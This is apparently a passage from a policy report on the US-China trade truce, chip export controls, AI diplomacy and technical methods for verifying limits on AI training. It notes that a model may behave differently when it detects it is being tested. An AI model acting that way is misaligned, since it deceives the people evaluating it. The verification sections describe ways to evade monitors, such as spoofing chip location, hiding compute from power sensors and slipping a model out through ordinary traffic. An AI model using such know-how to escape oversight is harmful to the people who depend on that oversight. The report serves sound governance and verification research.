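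Washington also reversed itself on AI chips. In April it had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls, by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as part of the bargain over magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for this, so Chinese pressure was probably not the only cause.

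An extension in August kept the truce in force until 10 November, but it nearly collapsed before then. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm that those companies owned by half or more. Chinese officials saw this as targeting thousands more companies. On 9 October China announced much wider controls, which resembled the American rules that had applied to ASML and TSMC. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Magnets worth $100 would be enough to bring a $100,000 machine under Chinese law. China would also decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips.

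Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff from 1 November. He met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and neither threat took effect.

### What each side gave up in Korea

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the most detailed public list of the terms and naturally presents the deal as an American victory.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspends the October 2025 rules and issues general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspends the rule on companies' affiliates for one year |
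| Tariffs | Suspends its retaliatory tariffs since March 2025 | Cuts the fentanyl tariffs by 10 points and keeps the higher "reciprocal" tariffs on hold until 10 November 2026 |
| Companies | Ends investigations of American chip firms | Suspends its measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for one year |
| Purchases and drugs | Buys 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028 and curbs exports of fentanyl ingredients | None |

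The White House said the general licences effectively removed the controls China had imposed since 2023. But China kept the licensing system it introduced in April 2025, so it could still slow deliveries. In May 2026 the White House was still reporting shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and in September it said the two sides were working to return shipments to "appropriate levels". China may have been breaking its promise or interpreting it narrowly, but Washington did not end the truce over the shortfall.

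The affiliates rule matters more to the model than the tariffs do. American officials usually describe export controls as security measures that are not open to negotiation, but they suspended this one for a year in return for minerals. This is the only case so far in which the United States has given up a security measure, even temporarily, under another country's economic pressure.

The bargain was also easy to check. American manufacturers know whether their magnets have arrived, and Chinese exporters know what tariff they pay. Neither government had to admit foreign officials, so the exposure cost *s* was close to zero. An agreement about how much computing power each side uses to train AI models would not produce such readily available evidence.

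At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two presidents created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to manage disputes over less sensitive goods and projects. The trade board is working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports on each side. In Washington in September, the leaders extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Accounts differ on what the later Shenzhen summit meant for the truce. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to maintain it. According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, its future depends on another meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent announced nothing specific on trade after Shenzhen, so the second account is safer.

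### Nvidia's chips and Beijing's suspicions

Shortly after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip again, Beijing began to discourage purchases of it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors", or hidden means of access and control. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to include tracking functions. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and no "kill switches" for disabling them remotely.

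The suspicion had some basis. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, had introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties had introduced a version in the House of Representatives. The bill would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location before export, starting within six months of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place, and the Commerce Department would study further security mechanisms. In its AI plan, released a week before the summons, the White House had also recommended exploring location checks. Congress had passed neither version by the end of 2025.

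In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. By December Nvidia had built optional software that could help customers locate their chips. A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing, so the bill, which was aimed at smuggling, would verify little about AI development. Beijing still objected, because a chip that can send its location to a foreign government might also send other information.

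Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20, if the American government received 25% of the revenue. The permission is not in the Korean deal, and there is no good reason to count it as a Chinese gain from the rare-earth controls. Chinese purchases have been small. In May 2026 Aidan Powers-Riggs wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Washington had approved the sales and Beijing was holding them up. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders were still scarce.

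In the same forum, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributes the delay more to a dispute over dependence than to concerns about spying. Chinese AI companies want the chips because domestic ones cannot replace them for some work, but officials concerned with security do not want them to be more than a stopgap while China develops its own chip industry.

If Beijing mainly fears hidden functions, engineers from both countries could perhaps support a future agreement by designing a device that each side can take apart and examine. That would not help if Beijing mainly wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The evidence does not show which motive counts for more, since both lead to the same policy. West Germany's worry about industrial spies in the 1960s was also both real and convenient.

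The United States tightened its export controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department required licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also required data-centre operators to get licences before providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, because Chinese companies can otherwise rent access abroad to chips they cannot import. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", but the meeting went ahead.

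### From Beijing to Shenzhen

AI became a topic at the presidential meetings partly because of Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic made available to a limited group in the spring of 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Lee writes that Chinese officials first dismissed it as hype or as a pretext for new restrictions. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. This made it riskier for Beijing to have no understanding with Washington.

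At the May summit, the two governments agreed to open talks, but the agreement was evidently loose. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese assessment, credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of the May and September meetings.

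The first substantial talks took place in New York in September, during trade consultations. On 20 September Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. Sedensky (2026) writes in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the system is meant to flag incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This made an agreement easier, but it also removed the one thing Beijing might have been willing to make concessions for.

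Four days later, as Xi's visit to Washington began in earnest, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi used the visit to call for safeguards. According to China's account of the talks, he said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). On 26 September both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents. According to the Chinese notice, the next round of the dialogue would be in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House also said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

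It is unclear whether the November round of talks took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said work on the dialogue had begun. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a discussion on 23 November about how the governments were moving forward (Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026)). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that may have been all that came of the promised round.

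### What both governments published, and what one official said

Both governments have confirmed only some of the results of these meetings, but news reports often describe all of them as signed agreements.

| Reported result | Who announced it | What nobody has specified |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in statements after the September summit | Who staffs it, what counts as an incident, and what happens after an alert |
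| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | China in a published notice, and Bessent in a speech | An agenda or a record of a November session |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent, as something he expected | Which tests, and whether results would be shared |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in a television interview | What they are |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview | Which decisions, and how anyone would know |

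The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump's interview with NBC after the Shenzhen meeting. He said it would be good to have them and that he and Xi had not discussed the definition. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry recorded Trump's call for cooperation on super intelligence but described no specific safety mechanism.

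The evidence for the military understanding is Bessent's account. Beijing spoke publicly only of keeping AI under human control, which a government could do in general while still letting a drone choose its own targets. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it.

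None of these results is binding, and nobody checks compliance with them. The incident channel could still be useful, because a prompt warning might stop officials from mistaking damage caused by the other country's AI system for a deliberate attack. But either government can stay silent about an embarrassing incident without breaking any rule, as the Soviet government did for two days after Chernobyl.

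### Why Washington refuses more

Trump stated the American objection at Shenzhen, where he rejected global rules that could control or stifle AI but accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

A second reason is the American lead. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that after the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. In November Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead, and said that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips.

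In the model, these beliefs keep *d* low and *c* high, because a government that expects to win a race sees little damage in letting it continue and a large sacrifice in slowing down. John Foster Dulles reasoned similarly about the Soviet Union in 1955. Bessent's confidence may be misplaced, and he had an obvious reason to sound confident while defending chip controls. But his department's actions fit what he said, since it offered an alert system and a discussion of testing methods, neither of which would slow an American company down.

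Domestic politics also weaken the administration's position. Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections, and American presidents can reverse a predecessor's promises, as Trump did in 2018 when he withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal. Beijing therefore has good reason to discount any American commitment that lacks the support of Congress. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks the détente will stay fragile unless both presidents restrain hardliners at home.

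### Why Beijing refuses more

Xi sounds much more willing than Trump to accept AI rules. He called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and repeated his appeal for coordination in Shenzhen. But he has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, and his statements don't show that China is closer to accepting verification. The country that is behind gains more from common rules because they restrain its rival, and calling for coordination commits it to nothing while the rival refuses.

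The questioning of Nvidia is the best indication of how he would regard such an offer. Beijing was suspicious of a chip that Chinese companies had chosen to buy and that Nvidia had weakened to meet American rules. Inspectors chosen by a foreign government, or monitoring devices it had approved, would seem far more dangerous. They could reveal how many advanced chips China has, where they are, and how many were smuggled in. Washington could then work out from China's shortages which controls were working. Khrushchev had a similar reason to keep inspectors away from his missiles, since he was hiding how few he had.

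Beijing also has ambitions that limits on AI would frustrate. According to Lee, Chinese officials see AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as a chance to leap ahead, so they write safety rules for agents while pushing companies to adopt them faster. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), an American assessment, interprets Xi's aims at the May summit as extending the truce, preventing new tariffs and export controls, and buying time. A country that expects to be stronger later has reason to delay any agreement that would lock in its present position.

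### A truce and a few undefined promises

On trade, each government accepted terms it disliked. The United States suspended a security control, and China postponed rules that would have given it great power over foreign manufacturers. But China can revive its October controls by an announcement, and Washington can let its suspensions expire. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, concluded in June that the two sides had prioritized preserving the truce and made no structural changes to the relationship. The November chip rule supports that judgment, since Washington added a major new restriction during the truce.

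The truce does bind the two governments in one sense. If either breaks it, the other can withhold something it needs, which is a stronger penalty than anything behind the AI promises. Its strength depends on how long each side needs the other's goods. Here is an example with invented numbers, using the model from the start:

| Situation for one government | *b* + *d* | *c* + *s* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
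| Trade truce while its factories need the other's supplies | 1 + 6 = 7 | 3 + 0 = 3 | accepts |
| The same truce after it has built its own supplies | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | lets it lapse |
| Monitored limits on AI training under the first level of pressure | 1 + 6 = 7 | 6 + 5 = 11 | refuses |

Pressure strong enough to suspend an export control can therefore be far too weak to open a data centre to inspectors. The last row of the example is generous because it assumes that a government would use all its trade pressure to obtain an AI agreement. Neither country did this in 2025 or 2026. China used rare earths against tariffs and export controls, and the United States excluded its chip controls from negotiation when it proposed the incident channel.

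For this reason the truce is not a case of either country accepting AI obligations under pressure. It is evidence only that each government will give up a measure it values when the other can quickly stop its factories or trade. The pressure may not last, because both governments are using the pause to reduce their dependence. American money is going into new mines and refineries, and Chinese money into chips, though Triolo doubts that the United States can solve its rare-earth problem quickly. The present terms expire on 10 January 2027, nearly four weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami.

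## What verifying AI development would require

Whether Washington or Beijing could accept monitored limits on AI depends largely on how much the monitors would see, which is the exposure cost *s*. An inspector who reads code inside a data centre learns much more than one who only reads a sensor on the power cable.

Monitors would have to find the chips, check what they were running, and confirm that safety tests were genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, groups the available tools into six layers. Two use devices attached to chips or data centres (network taps, and sensors for things like power use), and one uses security features inside the chips. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if fully built, could in principle verify compliance by itself, but only those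 last three are nearly ready.

### How large a forbidden training run would be

Most proposals limit the number of operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports limits from 10^24 to 10^27 in four draft agreements. We use 10^26 as an example. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume 4×10^14 useful operations a second.

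1. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so one chip does about 3.1×10^21 useful operations.
2. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 32,000 chips.
3. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, so 32,000 need about 39 MW.

The GB300, the Nvidia chip named in the Emirati licences, does roughly 2.5 times as much arithmetic at the same precision, so the run would need about 13,000 of them. Each uses more power, close to 2 kW including its share of the server, so total power falls only to about 25 MW. G42's licence covers up to 35,000 of these chips, enough to finish the run in about a month.

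A developer that can take longer needs fewer chips. About 8,000 H100s running for a full year could do the same work on less than 10 MW, and data centres become hard to recognise from above at roughly that size.

### Finding the chips

Supply-chain records are the most promising place to start, because nearly all advanced chips come from TSMC and only three firms make the fast memory they need. With existing technology, inspectors could record each new chip at the factory, track it to a registered data centre, check a random sample of the chips there, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed or swapped any.

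Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were H100s, they would be enough for about 30 runs like the example. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips.

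Satellites can find some data centres. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and usually has cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also inconclusive, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night too.

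Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the example run. But their 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Whistleblowers could also help, since a large secret site needs people to build, supply and run it, but a smaller one needs fewer.

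Chips could also report where they are. A server at a known place sends a signal, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it cannot seem nearer. Several servers can narrow down the area.

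The chip's key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can send the chip's reply from another location. Nobody has shown publicly that the keys in existing chips would withstand a determined government's attempts to extract them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a reliable system of this kind would take two to four years. A separate security processor added to existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another to install.

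Location reports expose less than visits, because they reveal only a rough area. That would help with military sites, where neither government wants foreigners counting equipment. But Beijing distrusts American chips, so it would probably want to supply part of the design.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask operators to account for how the chips were used. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the example run needs about 69 million. To rule out such a run, the operator has to show that at least 147 million chip-hours, or 68%, went to permitted work. If ten such data centres could work together on one run, each would have to account for about 97% of its chip-hours.

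**Rerunning a sample.** The operator logs every job, and the verifier picks some at random to be rerun at a data centre that both sides trust. If the operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are.

Repeating a job exactly is difficult because chips round their numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Verifiers who can't repeat a job exactly would have to tolerate small mismatches, which an operator could use to hide other work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reran trained models and got results identical to the last bit. This required matching the hardware, the software versions and the number of requests a chip handled at once. A program on an ordinary processor also predicted the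 exact results of several Nvidia chips, so a verifier might not need the same hardware.

Cankaya tested models answering requests, not models in training. Some software for compressed models still gave unpredictable results. The trusted data centre does not exist either. Both governments would need to be confident that no supplier had tampered with the centre's chips. The centre would output only whether a job matched, but the code and the model would have to be placed inside it, which makes this one of the most sensitive methods.

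*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a network tap, a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the data that passes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The verifier receives only the hashes and the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks about a particular hash, the operator has to produce matching data for a trusted facility to check. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that nothing except hashes reaches the verifier.

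Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. It would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training. In the worst case, a 200,000-chip cluster could still hide a one-terabyte model in its ordinary answers and send it out in under three days. Exact reruns would close most of this gap.

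A cruder approach restricts the connections between chips. Inspectors would check that chips worked in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything outside it. The slow links could carry text to users but not the large volumes of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and operators could use existing equipment. But the limits would hamper services that produce images or video, and new training methods that need less communication might get around them.

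In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use. Two studies that autumn tested a current sensor clamped around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU. Such a sensor gives inspectors an agreed place to measure, as the strategic points did in West Germany's nuclear plants.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program told training apart from ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not used to develop it. They then disguised training in four ways. The program detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, even though the disguise being tested was not used to develop it. Under the fourth, it detected 48–88%, and at least 98% after they added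 a further check.

Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that was trained only on recordings of permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, with a typical delay of three seconds. The test used one chip and a small model. It also showed that if the operator can corrupt the original recordings of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

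Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm, but inspectors would still need a way to combine readings from many chips before investigating.

Measuring the amount of computation is harder than recognising its type, because the energy used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) could not rule out, from power readings alone, that an Nvidia A100, an older chip, was doing hidden work greater than its entire declared capacity. In one experiment they actually hid 41%. The upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also rerun the declared work and restrict how the chip operated.

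If those percentages held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an operator who could hide 41% of its capacity would finish the example run in about 70 days, while one who could hide 5.9% would need 16 months. Power sensors are therefore most useful alongside reruns, which require much more access.

Sensors can also expose confidential information. Researchers have worked out the design of neural networks from the magnetic signals that chips give off, so an operator would want to control the level of detail in the readings.

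### Testing the model that people will use

A government might promise to test every powerful model for dangerous abilities before release. Its rival would want to know that the test was genuine and that the developer released the same model that was tested. The first government would want to keep the model secret, and whoever wrote the test might want to do the same with the questions.

Secure hardware could satisfy both. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, runs only code that both sides have approved and hides the data from the machine's owner. It would work like this:

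1. The developer loads the model, and the hardware computes a hash of it.
2. The approved test runs inside the protected area.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the hash, the identity of the test and the score.
4. Inspectors later compare the hash with that of the model in use.

Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature. But large models run across many chips, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) noted that the feature did not yet cover work on several chips at once. Ansari still listed this limit a year later. Existing chips may also not be secure enough to withstand tampering by a government that has them.

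The last step can be the hardest, because inspectors have to know about every copy in use. One solution is to keep the model in a few closely guarded data centres, but security strong enough to stop the best-resourced governments from stealing it could take years to build. If an agreement came before that security was ready, inspectors could watch the test in person and interview staff, though this would expose more confidential information. Tests also reveal less when a model detects signs that it is being tested, since it may behave differently in use.

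### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 4×10^24 three years later. The computation chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If both trends continued, the 25 MW run on GB300s would need less than a quarter of a megawatt in three years, far too little to detect by satellite.

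Developers also do more of their computing after the main training run. They refine the model with further training, and the model can use more computation on each answer. A limit on the main run covers neither. The draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence has a separate, much lower limit for later training. Monitoring ordinary use would be much more intrusive, because small models already run on laptops.

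Developers could also spread large training runs over many small sites connected by ordinary internet links, according to calculations in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The paper recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more buildings and companies under inspection. The draft treaty would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including some at universities and small firms. Verification would therefore become more intrusive as the technology improves, even if the rules keep the same purpose. Governments have less need to lower the threshold if they care only about the most powerful models at any given time, since those will probably still need the most computation.

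### Chips with built-in guarantees

Better hardware could make inspection less intrusive. Petrie and colleagues describe a design called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), in which a tamper-proof case holds an AI chip and a second, simpler processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this "guarantee processor", which can record the data and sign statements about it. The guarantee processors in many devices can combine their records to confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a size limit, without revealing its exact size. If somebody opens the case, the device erases its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

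Under an agreement that only verifies, the devices block nothing, so a state could leave at any moment by refusing to report.

Under an agreement that enforces a set of rules, the chips block forbidden work, such as a training run that exceeds a limit without the required safety checks. Changing the rules requires digital signatures from all or most of the member states. A government that wants to leave cannot simply unlock its existing chips. If it can make its own chips, it can leave gradually by producing new ones without the enforcement device, which gives the other members time to notice and react. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

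A hypothetical example shows the value of that delay. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and both defeat and a global catastrophe at 0. If leaving first gives it a 75% chance of winning when no catastrophe occurs, leaving is worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 before allowing for the risk of catastrophe. The state then gains by leaving only if it puts that risk below about 11%. If a slow exit gave rivals time to catch up and reduced the chance of winning to 60%, leaving would be worth at most 0.9, which is less than the 1 it gets by staying.

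Enforced rules have a danger that simple reporting does not. If one state secretly found a way to disable the devices, it could refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw and become the only member free of the rules. That possibility alone might stop a great power from joining.

Rival governments would also have to trust the hardware. Each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. Each could also supply a case for the device, with one case fitted inside the other. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they checked one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices.

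### What could start now

The table combines the estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with the results from 2026.

| Method | State of development | Time needed | What the other side would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, sample counts | Existing tools | Under a year | Number and location of chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews | Existing tools | Could start soon | Whatever staff reveal |
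| Chips that report their location | Partly developed | 2–4 years | Rough location |
| Power sensors that recognise types of work | Tests on single chips | Under 2 years | Power use, and some code during set-up |
| Network taps | Design only | Months for a demonstration | Hashes |
| Trusted data centre for reruns | Not built | Possibly years | Whether jobs match the log |
| Guarantee processor added to existing chips | Early development | 1–3 years | Agreed statements |
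| Guarantee processor built into new chips | Early development | 2–5 years, including replacement of old chips | Agreed statements |

These timelines apply only if governments want the systems and pay for them. They also exclude the negotiations over whose engineers design what, which could easily take longer than the engineering.

Whistleblower programmes need the least preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Employees who can speak to journalists or go to court are more likely to come forward than employees who would face prison, so this method would probably reveal more in the United States than in China.

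If the two governments wanted strong verification within a year, inspectors would need physical access to make up for the missing technology. They might need to read the code that companies run, which would expose some of the most valuable secrets either country has. To limit leaks, the host government could require them to live at the data centre and restrict their contact with home. If AI were advancing fast enough, what they had learned might be out of date within months or a few years.

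## Pressures that could move Washington and Beijing

Washington and Beijing would let foreign inspectors read code in their data centres only under great pressure. Weaker pressure would be enough once there are less intrusive ways to verify compliance, provided the pressure lasts until those methods are available.

In the model, a government compares signing with refusing, so a hardship that would continue either way gives it no reason to sign. Suppose American chip controls reduce China's payoff by 5 units a year. If Washington would keep them after China signed an AI agreement, China loses those 5 units whether or not it signs. The controls become part of *d*, the cost of no agreement, only if Washington offers to lift them in return. So far Washington has kept them out of the AI talks.

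### Chips, minerals, memory and electricity

| Pressure | Who feels it first | What could end it | What it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Chinese AI companies | Better Chinese chips | China's *d*, if Washington offers to lift them |
| Chinese control of rare earths | American factories | New mines and refineries elsewhere | America's *d*, so far only in trade talks |
| Memory shortage | Buyers of phones and computers | New memory factories | Very little |
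| Electricity shortage | Builders of data centres | New power plants and lines | *c*, slightly down |
| Heavy AI spending | Technology companies' shareholders | A fall in investment | America's *c*, up |

Chips are the strongest of these pressures. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a commentary written before the May summit, Chris McGuire put China's output of AI computing power this year at about 2% of what American firms have. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, added that Chinese companies call the chip controls the biggest constraint on their work.

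The same controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry faster. AsiaOne reports that Bessent linked China's few orders for Nvidia's H200 to its effort to develop its own chips. If China's output started at 2% of America's and doubled relative to it every year, China would catch up in five to six years. If tighter controls persuaded Beijing to spend enough to triple its relative output each year, it would catch up in about three and a half. Chips with built-in guarantees may need up to five years to develop and spread, so at the faster pace American leverage could be gone before those chips are ready.

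These growth rates are invented, and controls may slow China's progress instead. The effect depends largely on what Washington restricts. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers the customers that Nvidia loses, while a ban on ASML's machines limits how many chips they can make. McGuire thinks the controls have materially slowed China despite their loopholes, though nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without them.

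The memory shortage is large but gives governments little reason to negotiate. Android Authority reported in December that the market research firm IDC estimates AI takes about half of available memory capacity and expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026. A limit on AI chips would make phones cheaper, but no government is likely to open its data centres for that reason.

The electricity shortage has a small effect in the other direction. The International Energy Agency projected in November that data centres would double their power use by 2030, and it named slow grid connections as one of the main limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable. A company that cannot get power for a new data centre gives up less when its government promises not to fill it with chips, so the shortage lowers *c*, the cost of the obligation, although companies expect to get the power eventually.

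### What a three-trillion-dollar bet does to American incentives

By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The effect on American growth is smaller than that sum suggests. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had raised output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom.

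While the boom lasts, it raises America's *c*, because a cap on training would threaten the income investors expect from this spending, and the companies would lobby hard against it.

A slump might make an agreement easier, because AI companies that were short of money might find a limit attractive if it also bound their Chinese rivals. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht draws a parallel with the naval race after the First World War, which stopped only in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

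One weakness in the parallel is that the British government paid for its own battleships, whereas private investors pay for most American data centres, so Washington would not feel the cost of the race in its budget. If a crash came, its first response would more likely be to protect the industry than to restrict it.

### Cyberattacks and agents that exceed their instructions

Official warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks became much more concrete in November. At the start of the month, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts could see AI finding far more software flaws but had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks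 since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which dates the campaigns to at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

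Many attackers, both criminal and state-sponsored, use Artex, a framework that automates break-ins with AI agents. Reports link it to a breach at the European Commission. Frameworks like this are cheap to run, search thoroughly and learn immediately from failed attempts, but they are also easy to detect, at least for now.

The attacks hurt many countries but raise *d* less than the damage suggests. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A government can therefore protect itself without its rival's help. A limit on future training runs would also do nothing about the cheap open models attackers have already downloaded.

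Washington and Beijing can also blame each other for AI-powered cyberattacks. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official has voiced concern about what AI will do to cybersecurity. The pressure could grow, since the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)). But if each government sees the other as the source, the attacks will make both less willing to admit inspectors and so raise *s*, the exposure cost.

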